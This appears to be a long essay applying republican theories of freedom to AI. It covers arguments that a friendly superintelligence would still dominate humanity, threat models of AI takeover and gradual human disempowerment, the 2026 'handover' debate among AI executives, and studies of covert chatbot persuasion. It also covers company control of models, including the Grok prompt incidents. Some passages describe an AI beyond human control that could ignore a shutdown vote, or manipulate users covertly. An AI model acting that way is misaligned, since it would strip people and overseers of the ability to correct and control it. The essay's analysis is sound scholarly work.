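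Sparrow considers an AI that asks people what they want and then finds the best way to do it, as a civil service carries out the decisions of a parliament. He agrees that AI can be useful in this way, but such an AI meets only the requirement to listen. If humanity voted to switch it off and the AI thought the vote was a mistake, it would comply only by choice, so people would still depend on its goodwill.

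Sparrow then considers an AI whose makers have guaranteed that it will never want to harm anyone. He admits that this case strains republican intuitions, but he still thinks the AI would dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. Only an AI that could not act against human interests would leave them free. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine unable to form certain desires would be a genuine agent. A fixed limit would also be dangerous if the machine's idea of human interests differed from people's own.

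Republican theorists should take the hardwired AI more seriously than Sparrow does. Successful hardwiring would work like the disabling phobia that Pettit accepts as protection. But somebody has to choose the wiring. If a company's engineers fixed an AI's idea of human interests in 2030, people born in 2060 would live under rules they had no part in making and could not change. Lovett might regard the AI as a small threat to freedom because it would have little discretion. Pettit would ask how those people controlled the rules.

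Sparrow also applies Pettit's eyeball test. People would have good reason to please the AI, as dogs please their owners, and would struggle to make plans while guessing how it might respond.

### Luck's comparison with God

Luck uses an analogy with flying to explain why it matters whether Sparrow is right. People board planes although some crash, because the best outcome is a safe arrival. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they could refuse to board without knowing the odds. If Sparrow is right, people could likewise reject superintelligence without knowing the odds of a catastrophe, because even the best outcome would be bad. Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, took a more favorable view of that outcome. Luck quotes him as saying in 2015 that people want to be the family pet.

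Luck tests the argument by replacing the AI with God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, from which Swinburne infers that God is perfectly good. The test requires only a God who has at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the friendly AI and who could intervene in the world, whether or not God ever has. Pettit had also linked the two, writing in 1997 that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he described.

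Almost everything Sparrow says about the AI applies to this God. A good God might interfere only for people's benefit, but God would decide what benefited them. God might consult people before acting, but they could not remove God if they objected. Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. The comparison weakens Sparrow's doubt about whether a hardwired AI would be an agent, however. A perfectly good God cannot want anything immoral, yet few people conclude that God is not an agent, so an AI that could not want to be unfriendly might also be an agent.

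The same premises imply that people should want God not to exist. Anyone who wants God to exist must either find a relevant difference between God and the AI or reject a premise.

God and an AI differ in ways that do not save Sparrow's argument. God is good by definition, whereas an AI's makers would have to find out whether they had made it good. Sparrow cannot rely on this difference, because he claims his argument holds even if the AI is certainly friendly. People also decide whether to build an AI but have no say in whether God exists. That affects what they should do, but Luck is asking what they should want. Alternatively, a republican could accept the conclusion and hope that there is no God.

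Luck rejects the first premise, that people should want to be free, at least in the unlimited form the argument needs. He describes a future in which a friendly AI that cannot act against human interests gives humanity technologies that make it decadent. To protect its luxuries, humanity attacks every alien civilisation that has, or is close to having, a superintelligence, and in time destroys or dominates all other sentient life. A second future is the same, except that the AI can act against human interests and stops the attack. Only the second AI dominates humanity, but Luck thinks the second future is plainly better.

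Luck concludes that people should want optimal freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while leaving room for a dominator that interferes only when it is right to do so. Such a dominator would also weigh the harm of interfering, so it would stop a parent who burned a child with a cigarette but not one who scolded a child a little too harshly. Luck finds some support in Anca Gheaus's work on the family. She argues that parents should keep some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy, but that families should minimize this power. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, and does not claim that adults are like children.

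The two futures do show that freedom from domination cannot outweigh everything else. Many republicans already accept this, and Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. A republican could even defend the second AI on republican grounds, since it prevents humanity from dominating everyone else.

Luck tells his readers that the AI is right, but the people in his story would know only that something much stronger had overruled them, as a tyrant's subjects do. They would also be in a worse position than the children Gheaus discusses, who grow up and whose parents answer to courts in the meantime. Luck says he is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of dominator. His argument shows that people could reasonably welcome such an agent if they knew they had one, but it does not explain how they would know.

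### What people would lose

Being dominated by an AI is only one way of losing power to it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes power over other people from the power to do things. A basketball coach has power over the players but does not disempower them if they agree to it and the coach uses it to develop their skills. One party can also gain power to do things without reducing another's. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients can do more as well. An increase in AI's power therefore does not necessarily make people less powerful.

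Bales distinguishes three losses. Domination, in his sense, is illegitimate power over people, whether or not anyone uses it. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good life, with food, shelter and friendships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. One can occur without another. In one of his scenarios, AI systems take over the rest of the Milky Way and leave most of the Earth's resources to humans, who may live well but have no say in most of what happens.

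Unused domination needs the fewest assumptions. It would plausibly exist once highly capable AI systems ran armies and economies and could ignore human interests. Bales thinks active domination is less certain. The systems would have to be strong enough to overpower people but still have a use for their labour or be at risk from their resistance, and force would have to serve them better than trade. A much stronger system might have no reason to deal with people at all.

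Large-scale incapacitation or disenfranchisement becomes more likely if an AI has a goal without limits. A trading system told to make as much money as possible, forever, could always use more resources, unlike one asked whether to make a single trade in the next minute. Bales thinks the case for expecting the more extreme goals and abilities is speculative.

Bales assumes that the AI has no concern for human flourishing. A friendly superintelligence would not want to incapacitate people, and might give them longer lives and more to do. They would still be subject to its power, even if it never used it, and they would also be disenfranchised if it made civilisation's main decisions. Sparrow's argument depends only on that unused power, so most of Bales's doubts about takeover don't undermine it. The argument doesn't settle how well people would live under that power.

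### The handover dispute

Some people who build AI expect it to rule. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who told her that he saw no alternative to AI rule once superintelligence arrived. He did not want people to lose power permanently to an AI, but he thought that was much better than everyone dying. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation that humans will lose their primacy the "silent consensus".

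AI executives began to publicly reject rule by a benevolent superintelligence in November 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that curing cancer in exchange for all agency and control was a terrible sales pitch. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he also rejected the future Elon Musk has long predicted, in which superintelligence leaves humans "like pet Labradors". On 22 November, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, days after a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude.

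Three days later, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that these remarks were aimed at Anthropic. According to people familiar with the company's internal discussions, some employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also described an old company slide, revealed in litigation, whose "vision for a better world" was a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Supporters of handing over decisions compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are safer than human drivers.

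The article also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026, he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

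Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy does. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He wrote that this argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI".

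Amodei and Sparrow agree that good decisions do not give anyone a right to rule, but they disagree about whether people could keep control of a superintelligence. Amodei wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI, which requires that they be able to overrule it. In his fourth premise, Sparrow denies that they could overrule a superintelligence. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is closer to Sparrow's position. It warns that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that pursues the goals its makers intend, may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. OpenAI therefore proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Sparrow would stop the research, while OpenAI wants to continue it within the limits.

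Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubts the denial and thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record but argues that no AI company has a stable plan for building superintelligence and keeping humans in charge. His objection matters more than whether Amodei is sincere, because a handover could happen even if nobody wanted it.

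### Where a task ends and governing begins

Amodei accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society, which he opposes, with AI that completes a task by itself, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks automating tasks can save lives, but he would consider limits where AI builds its own successors or where people lose their jobs too quickly to adapt. He also thinks no single decision-maker should settle such questions. Society, governments, companies and consumers would each settle some of them.

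His own examples illustrate the difference between working without help and governing. A passenger tells a self-driving car where to go, and the car gains no authority over anyone. Distributing a society's resources is harder to classify, because an AI could complete the task from beginning to end, but the task is also a large part of what governments do. How much an AI does without help therefore cannot settle whether it governs. That depends more on whose choices the work affects and whether those people can take the decision back.

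A society's ability to take back power it has given to an AI may shrink over time. Suppose a country gives ambulance dispatch to an AI that saves 500 more lives a year than its human dispatchers did. In the first year, the health ministry could switch the AI off and recall the dispatchers, and 500 more people would die each year. After ten years, the dispatchers have retired and nobody has trained replacements, so if the ministry switched the AI off, 5,000 people would die before a new service was ready. The AI would still be doing the same task, but the ministry would find it very hard to refuse any demand from the AI or the company supplying it.

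Ball's *The Silent Consensus*, published in Hyperdimensional, describes how this could happen throughout an economy. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, even people who use AI. Human managers only slow the company down, so its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If competition pushes other companies to do the same, people lose control of commerce without anyone having decided that they should. Amodei's view that no single decision-maker should settle these questions offers little protection here, because each decision-maker considers only some of the tasks.

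*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari on a related fear. He expects that within 5 to 20 years nobody may understand finance, politics or science. People could then keep the formal right to decide without being able to judge what they were deciding.

Anthropic's own work illustrates how hard it is to draw the line. Amodei wrote that the company does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that he did not say where the limit should be. Anthropic stated in its share-offering documents that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and that each version speeds up development of the next.

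Amodei's distinction therefore works for a single decision made today but can fail for many decisions made over years. The health ministry could preserve the distinction by continuing to train dispatchers and letting them run the service for a few days each year. This would cost money and probably lead to some deaths. If efficiency never justifies giving up self-determination, as Amodei argues, the ministry should accept both.

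### The company in the AI's place

A superintelligence confined by humans would be subject to whoever controlled its confinement. Sparrow comes close to this point when he asks why researchers focus so much on friendliness and so little on power. He suspects that this focus suits them, because organisations that already have vast power over their users fund much of the work. If people accepted that a benevolent dictatorship is still a dictatorship, they might start to question the power of those organisations too.

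If the company controlling the AI takes the AI's place in his premises, the first two still hold. Pettit wrote his definition with people and organisations in mind, and nobody needs to ask whether a company is a genuine agent.

The premise about friendliness also holds for companies. Engineers cannot hardwire a board of directors to be friendly, as they could the AI. Even if a company's founders care deeply about safety, founders leave, investors change and a company short of money may behave differently from one that has plenty. However, a court can bind a board, whereas Sparrow assumes that nothing could bind a superintelligence.

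The premise about interfering at will is only partly true. An AI company can close an account, raise a price or change how its model answers, but it cannot imprison or tax anyone. If it controlled a superintelligence, it could interfere in anything the AI could.

The fourth premise is false of today's companies. Governments can fine them or close their data centres, and their staff can refuse to work. Dean Ball explains in *These Parchment Barriers* why such checks might not last. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate with them, but a state with autonomous weapons and an automated bureaucracy might need very few people. Ball is writing about states, but a company that replaced its engineers with obedient AI would need few people too. If it also controlled a superintelligence that no government could match, the fourth premise would be true of it.

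The argument supports a weaker conclusion about today's companies, which is that they dominate people to some degree in the choices that depend on their products. Outside checks can reduce this domination without stopping AI research. If a company had firm control of a superintelligence, the argument would support Sparrow's full conclusion, except that the master would be the company rather than the AI. Research that makes AI obey its developers reduces the AI's independent power over everyone, but it also increases what the developers can do with the AI.

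Luck's reply does little to justify such a company's power. The dominator he considers acceptable interferes only when it is right to do so, and nobody has reason to expect this of a business that answers to whoever holds its voting shares.

Amodei's argument against autocracy also applies to companies. He partly accepts this, since his post warned against AI companies usurping power. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that he and his competitors have already decided to build the technology without asking voters. It also quotes a February 2026 podcast in which he suggested that representative governments might have input into Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. He added that he would not do this today because the legislative process is so slow, which is an argument from efficiency for leaving the decision with the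 company.

Amodei could answer that a company writing rules for its own product is not governing anybody, since customers can go elsewhere. This is a good answer for customers who can easily leave, but a poor one for a health ministry that has no dispatchers to fall back on.

### The five questions

A friendly superintelligence could interfere in almost any choice, including by changing what people believe and want. It would presumably interfere rarely, but it would still be able to interfere in just as many choices.

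A tenant can find another landlord and a citizen can sometimes emigrate, but nobody could leave the rule of a superintelligence that had the same power everywhere. People can avoid such rule only by not building the superintelligence, though once it is built they can take back particular tasks for as long as somebody still knows how to do them.

On Sparrow's assumptions, no outside check would work once the AI existed. OpenAI's limits are meant to preserve such a check by keeping AI from getting too far ahead of the people overseeing it, but they would work only if outsiders could verify and enforce them. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and concedes that interpreting the standards would take judgement.

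If the AI escaped its makers' control, it would dominate them along with everyone else, but if it obeyed them, its makers would dominate everyone else. In Ball's scenario, there may be no identifiable dominator for some time, because competition makes owners give up control whether or not they want to.

Somebody would have to enforce a ban on building superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in Congress in September 2026, would create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. The agency would have considerable power over researchers and companies, but courts and voters could restrain it. Ball's remedies would restrict information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry, according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*. The article objects that this would give a handful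 of companies, presumably including his employer, a government-protected monopoly.

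## Company power over what users see and believe

A company can influence what people believe without having a superintelligence. Whoever runs a chatbot decides how it answers questions about politics, and social media companies were already deciding which posts each user saw. Writers in the republican tradition developed their arguments about social media before chatbots became common. How well those arguments apply to chatbots depends partly on how much a company could change people's minds if it tried, which researchers have begun to measure.

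### Domination by algorithm

Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that the algorithms that select posts and adverts already dominate people at two levels. At the individual level, they can shape what users do and think. He imagines a man who shops online for an engagement ring in a private browsing window so that ring adverts won't appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he takes precautions, much as a slave learns to work around a master's moods. In Hamilton's more serious example, an experiment that Facebook facilitated, researchers altered how much positive or negative content people saw in their feeds, and the emotions in those people's own posts shifted in the same direction.

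The ring example is weak by Hamilton's own standard. He follows Pettit in treating interference as unjust only when it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices, so a passenger who unknowingly takes somebody's favourite seat on the train does no wrong. An advertising system that reveals a marriage proposal is more like that passenger than a master. The feed is a better example because people at the company decide what it promotes. Hamilton cites press reports that Mark Zuckerberg rejected proposed limits on inflammatory posts because he feared they would hurt the business.

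A company can affect the politics of countries that have little control over it. Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and Facebook had to decide whether to block the material. Before an important election in Turkey, Elon Musk agreed to the government's demands that his platform X censor some posts. The people affected had no say in either decision. Technology also changes faster than the law, which leaves companies to regulate themselves. When Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, OpenAI cut off his access. The company had made a decision about an election, though Hamilton thinks it may have been reasonable.

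*Digital Domination* (Aytac 2022), an earlier article with the same main title, describes this as quasi-public power. Social media companies partly dictate the terms on which people take part in public debate, so they can interfere with choices people make as citizens. This blurs the distinction between dominium and imperium, because a private party exercises power that republicans would normally expect a constitution to restrain.

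Hamilton proposes that companies explain their recommendations and make them easy to override, as Apple already lets users ask an app not to track them. He puts more weight on political institutions through which people can contest what algorithms do, and he wants these to be supranational, like the European Union, because the companies operate across borders. Explanations and overrides would help users, but a company can usually withdraw a setting it has granted, and only the political institutions would give people outside the company a check on its power.

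Hamilton concedes that recent research has dispelled some fears about social media, and that newspapers and television have long had a similar power. He answers that the potential to influence people is enough to make them unfree. This goes too far, because anyone with an audience has some potential to influence it. To tell a dominating company from a popular columnist, we need to know how much the company could influence people and whether it would do so by deceiving them.

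### How persuasive AI is

The strongest evidence that AI can change minds comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy before and after discussing it by text for about 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

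The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with the control group, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more. Nineteen professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, shifted opinion by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

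Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They still lost by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters did. This cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12, so its advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply.

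AI also raised more money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of this influence faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. They found no lasting effect on donations. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42 per cent of AI's effect remained after one month.

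Changing someone's mind does not by itself interfere with them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Pettit's definition of interference covers manipulation but not persuasion, so a chatbot that argues openly and truthfully for a tax cut leaves its user as free as before, however good its arguments are.

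However, users seem poor at noticing when a chatbot crosses that line. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as closely associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,996 Americans who discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was allowed to lie. The model could substantially raise or lower their belief, depending on its instructions. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

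Whoever builds or instructs the model controls both safeguards. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier can also decide which positions its models will argue for. If rival campaigns all rely on the same few models, this gives the supplier influence over the contest even when every campaign has equal access.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A company that wanted to steer opinion would probably not announce it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had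 a single, openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through such a conversation.

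Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. Campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to highly persuasive AI, but he finds no evidence that they have used it effectively outside experiments.

If domination depends on what a company has the capacity to do, whether or not it does it, a republican can set Tadepalli's finding aside. The eight-week experiment is harder to dismiss, because the researchers tested that capacity directly by doing what a hostile company might do and measuring the result. If a company's best covert effort would change the mind of about one user in a hundred, it has little power over what any particular user believes, and Hamilton's claim about the individual level looks exaggerated.

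The experiment may not have tested the best effort a company could make. The chatbot had only eight weeks and argued about one policy, which may not come up often in ordinary use. A company could cover many subjects for years and train its models on the arguments that had worked. It could also wait for users to ask for advice about politics, which falls somewhere between the two methods in the experiment. The result is good evidence that companies don't have a strong covert power today, but weaker evidence about what a determined owner could build.

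A small effect on individuals can still change the result of a close national vote. Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum, 4 million of them use the same assistant, and half of those users favour the side that the company wants to defeat. If the assistant's covert arguments change the minds of 1 in 100 of these 2 million people, 20,000 votes switch sides and the margin shifts by 40,000 votes, or 0.4 per cent of the total. That would reverse a result of 50.1 to 49.9. This calculation assumes that people who change their answer to a survey question also change their vote, which they often may not.

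In this example hardly any voter has lost much freedom, but the electorate may have lost control of the outcome. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, thinks that republicans obscure such differences by combining several concerns into one ideal. He prefers to treat liberty, equality between people and collective self-determination separately, and to measure liberty by the probability of interference. He also thinks that removing every possibility of domination is neither possible nor desirable. The persuasion experiments support his first point, because they lead to different conclusions about the user and the electorate. But Hamilton's two levels mark much the same distinction, so republicans can accept the point without giving up their view of freedom.

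### What happened to Grok

In 2025 the public saw several times how easily a company can alter a chatbot that millions of people use. Grok, the chatbot of xAI, a company Musk founded, answers users' questions on X. Like other chatbots, it has a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation. Changing the prompt alters the answers everyone receives, usually within minutes and without new training.

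In February, users discovered an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking, and the company reversed it. On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to xAI, somebody had made an unauthorised change early that morning that directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to monitor Grok round the clock, stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and publish its prompts.

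A worse incident followed in July, after xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt instructing it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the line and apologised. It mainly blamed a separate software update, live for 16 hours, which had restored old instructions and made Grok echo extremist posts by users. If xAI's account is right, outsiders could read only part of what was steering Grok.

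The company described these episodes as mistakes or breaches of its own policy. A less conspicuous change came from Musk himself. Grok had answered that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. The New York Times reported that on 10 July Musk called this answer idiotic and promised to fix it. By the next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates, one of Musk's preoccupations.

Nobody has shown that any of this changed what users believe, and the cruder changes were so obvious that they failed within hours. But Pettit asks how easily the power-holder could interfere, and an unnamed xAI employee could apparently change Grok's politics with little difficulty. The new reviews may have made this harder for employees, but they did not prevent the owner from having an answer changed because he disliked it.

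### Rules that companies write for their models

Other companies have published longer rules for their models' behavior, and some of these rules also restrict the company. Anthropic's January 2026 version of Claude's constitution forbids the model to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme societal, military or economic control. Anthropic shares Ball's worry that AI could replace the soldiers and officials on whom rulers depend, so it wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse such requests, even from Anthropic. Claude should judge legitimacy by whether those seeking power are using a fair process and acting openly, and whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account.

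OpenAI covers concentrated power more briefly in its Model Spec, first published in 2024. In the 2025 revisions, it wrote that humanity should control how AI behaves, and committed not to let its models be used for large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic life. It also tells its models not to steer users towards an agenda, including by leaving out relevant facts, and not to treat revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. Anthropic has a similar rule against manipulation, and tells Claude to be suspicious of any influence on a user that it would not be comfortable disclosing. A chatbot like the covert one in the eight-week experiment would break both companies' rules.

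But the companies can rewrite these rules. Maas (2025) explains why that matters in *Freedom in the Digital Age* by dividing the people around an AI system into the "shapers", who develop and deploy it, and the "affected", who live with the results. She argues that publishing how a system works does not correct the imbalance between them, because a dictator can be open about how he intends to rule. Consulting the public does not correct it either if the company chooses whom to invite and what to do with their suggestions. She compares such consultation to voluntary ethics guidelines, which are notoriously ineffective.

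In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic instructs the model to refuse to help with a power grab, even one by Anthropic. If the training works, executives who wanted that help would first have to retrain Claude, which would take time and the cooperation of staff, some of whom might object or tell a journalist. Pettit counts this kind of difficulty as reducing domination. But Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist retraining, even when it has good reason to think the company is guilty of extreme misconduct. This is sound, since a model that could veto its own correction would hold a power nobody controlled, but it means the refusal lasts only as long as the company leaves it in place. Anthropic also limits the constitution to its general-access models and acknowledges that it trains some specialised models that do not fully fit it.

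A rule of this kind makes the company's power slightly less arbitrary. Staff, customers and reporters can quote it when the company breaks it, and a court might treat a broken public promise as deception. This discourages the company from breaking the rule, but it can still do so, or amend the rule first. xAI published Grok's prompts in May, and outsiders could read the line about politically incorrect claims in July, but they could not stop it from taking effect.

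Maas would add legal force, or what she calls "teeth". The law could require developers to include an independent person in the design of a system. That person would suggest whose views the developers should hear and check that they take them into account. Developers would have to disclose what they did with the advice, and the people consulted could challenge that. For a constitution or a Model Spec, this might mean that a company could change its rules on political manipulation only after giving notice and answering objections in front of someone it did not appoint. Maas calls the general aim "design for non-domination", and thinks it depends more on institutions than on features of the software. Lazar demands explanations because he regards companies that use AI in this way as governing people, and people need explanations to judge whether they are being governed legitimately.

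### Whether users can simply leave

Someone who distrusts Grok can stop using it. If users lose little by leaving, the company has no more hold over them than a newspaper has over its readers. Hamilton replies that data collection is so widespread that avoiding it would mean almost entirely disconnecting from the internet, because companies like Google gather data through email and document storage that people need for work. Hamilton adds that people who leave a platform still live under the politicians and laws that its remaining users vote for.

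His first reply applies better to Google than to chatbots. iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad* reports that researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half for 14 days and the rest for one day. More than 84 per cent used AI mainly for productivity, yet the researchers detected no change in how long the two-week group worked each day, and that group ended up slightly less lonely. People who agree to be paid to abstain are probably less dependent on AI than those who refuse, and two weeks is a short time. Even so, the result suggests that many individuals could stop using a chatbot without losing much, though workers whose employers build their jobs around AI are in a different position.

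Being able to leave easily protects users from influence they can see. Anyone who dislikes an openly persuasive chatbot can close the window, which is why Velez and colleagues consider the large effect of open persuasion less worrying than it sounds. Being able to leave protects users much less from covert influence, because those who do not know that a chatbot is misleading them have no reason to leave. They would need someone else, such as an auditor, journalist or employee, to find out. Covert persuasion is currently weak, and this protects users more than their freedom to leave does.

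Hamilton's second reply applies fully to chatbots. In the referendum example, even a voter who has never used the assistant is bound by the result.

### The five questions

The choices at stake include what people read, say and vote for, which are among the most important basic liberties. A company can interfere with them by closing an account, having its model refuse to argue for a position, or misrepresenting the facts. It can do the first two easily and completely. Misrepresentation that it has to hide seems to have little effect on any one person, though it might be enough to decide a very close vote.

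Most people lose little by giving up a chatbot, at least for a few weeks, but they lose much more by giving up email and search. A citizen can't escape a company's effect on an election without leaving the country.

The checks that work on this power are mostly informal. Users noticed what had gone wrong with Grok, and xAI fixed it because it was embarrassed. This would not have worked against a subtle change, and it did not help the Rohingya, who needed Facebook to act and could not make it do so. The companies' own rules help outsiders to complain, but the companies still decide what to do.

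The dominator is usually easy to name, and in Grok's case the owner announced the change himself. Maas sees a structure behind the individual companies, in which governments let innovators release new products first and regulate them afterwards. People who are safe from one company therefore remain exposed to whoever releases the next unregulated product. If she is right, restraining xAI would help its users but would not reduce that exposure.

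A public body that controlled what chatbots tell people about politics could steer opinion more effectively than any company, because it could give every model the same instruction. Turkey's demands on X show that governments will use a company's control over speech when they can. A body that could only make companies disclose changes to their models and respond when those changes are challenged would be less dangerous, as long as it had no say in what the models tell people.

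## Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

A company's rules for its models last only as long as the people in charge want to keep them. Musk is in charge at xAI, but OpenAI and Anthropic adopted unusual legal structures to stop any executive or investor from having that much control. The founders of both companies worried about who would control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

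### The 2017 emails

Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Two years later they decided that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed and began to negotiate over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and to have initial control, which he said would soon shrink.

In September 2017, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, might create. He told Musk that it would therefore be a bad idea to set up a company in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had assured them that he did not want to control AGI in the end. Sutskever's objection holds even if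 Musk meant this, because it concerns what the structure would have allowed him to do. Pettit objects to a kindly master on the same grounds.

Sutskever also told Altman that he and Brockman did not understand why Altman cared so much about being chief executive, and so could not fully trust his judgement. Musk replied that he had had enough, and that they should either do something on their own or keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Musk left in 2018. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, report that OpenAI's lawyers later said he left because he had failed to get control.

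OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and put it under the nonprofit's board. The directors had no duty to earn profits for shareholders, and they could dismiss the company's chief executive.

### The dismissal of Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists and staff who held valuable shares campaigned to bring him back. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed it. Altman was chief executive again within five days. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

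*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review later attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. The episode therefore provides little evidence of how OpenAI would handle a dispute over a dangerous model, but it does show that the board's legal power was limited in practice. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without employees and investors, who wanted him back.

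Hundreds of OpenAI employees contested a decision they thought was bad and won, so it would be too simple to conclude that a dictator had escaped his only check. But they could do this because they could all leave together for a rival employer, and OpenAI would have been worth very little without them. The about 100 million people using ChatGPT each week had no comparable way to influence who ran the company.

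### The restructuring of 2025

OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, began reviewing the proposal in October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

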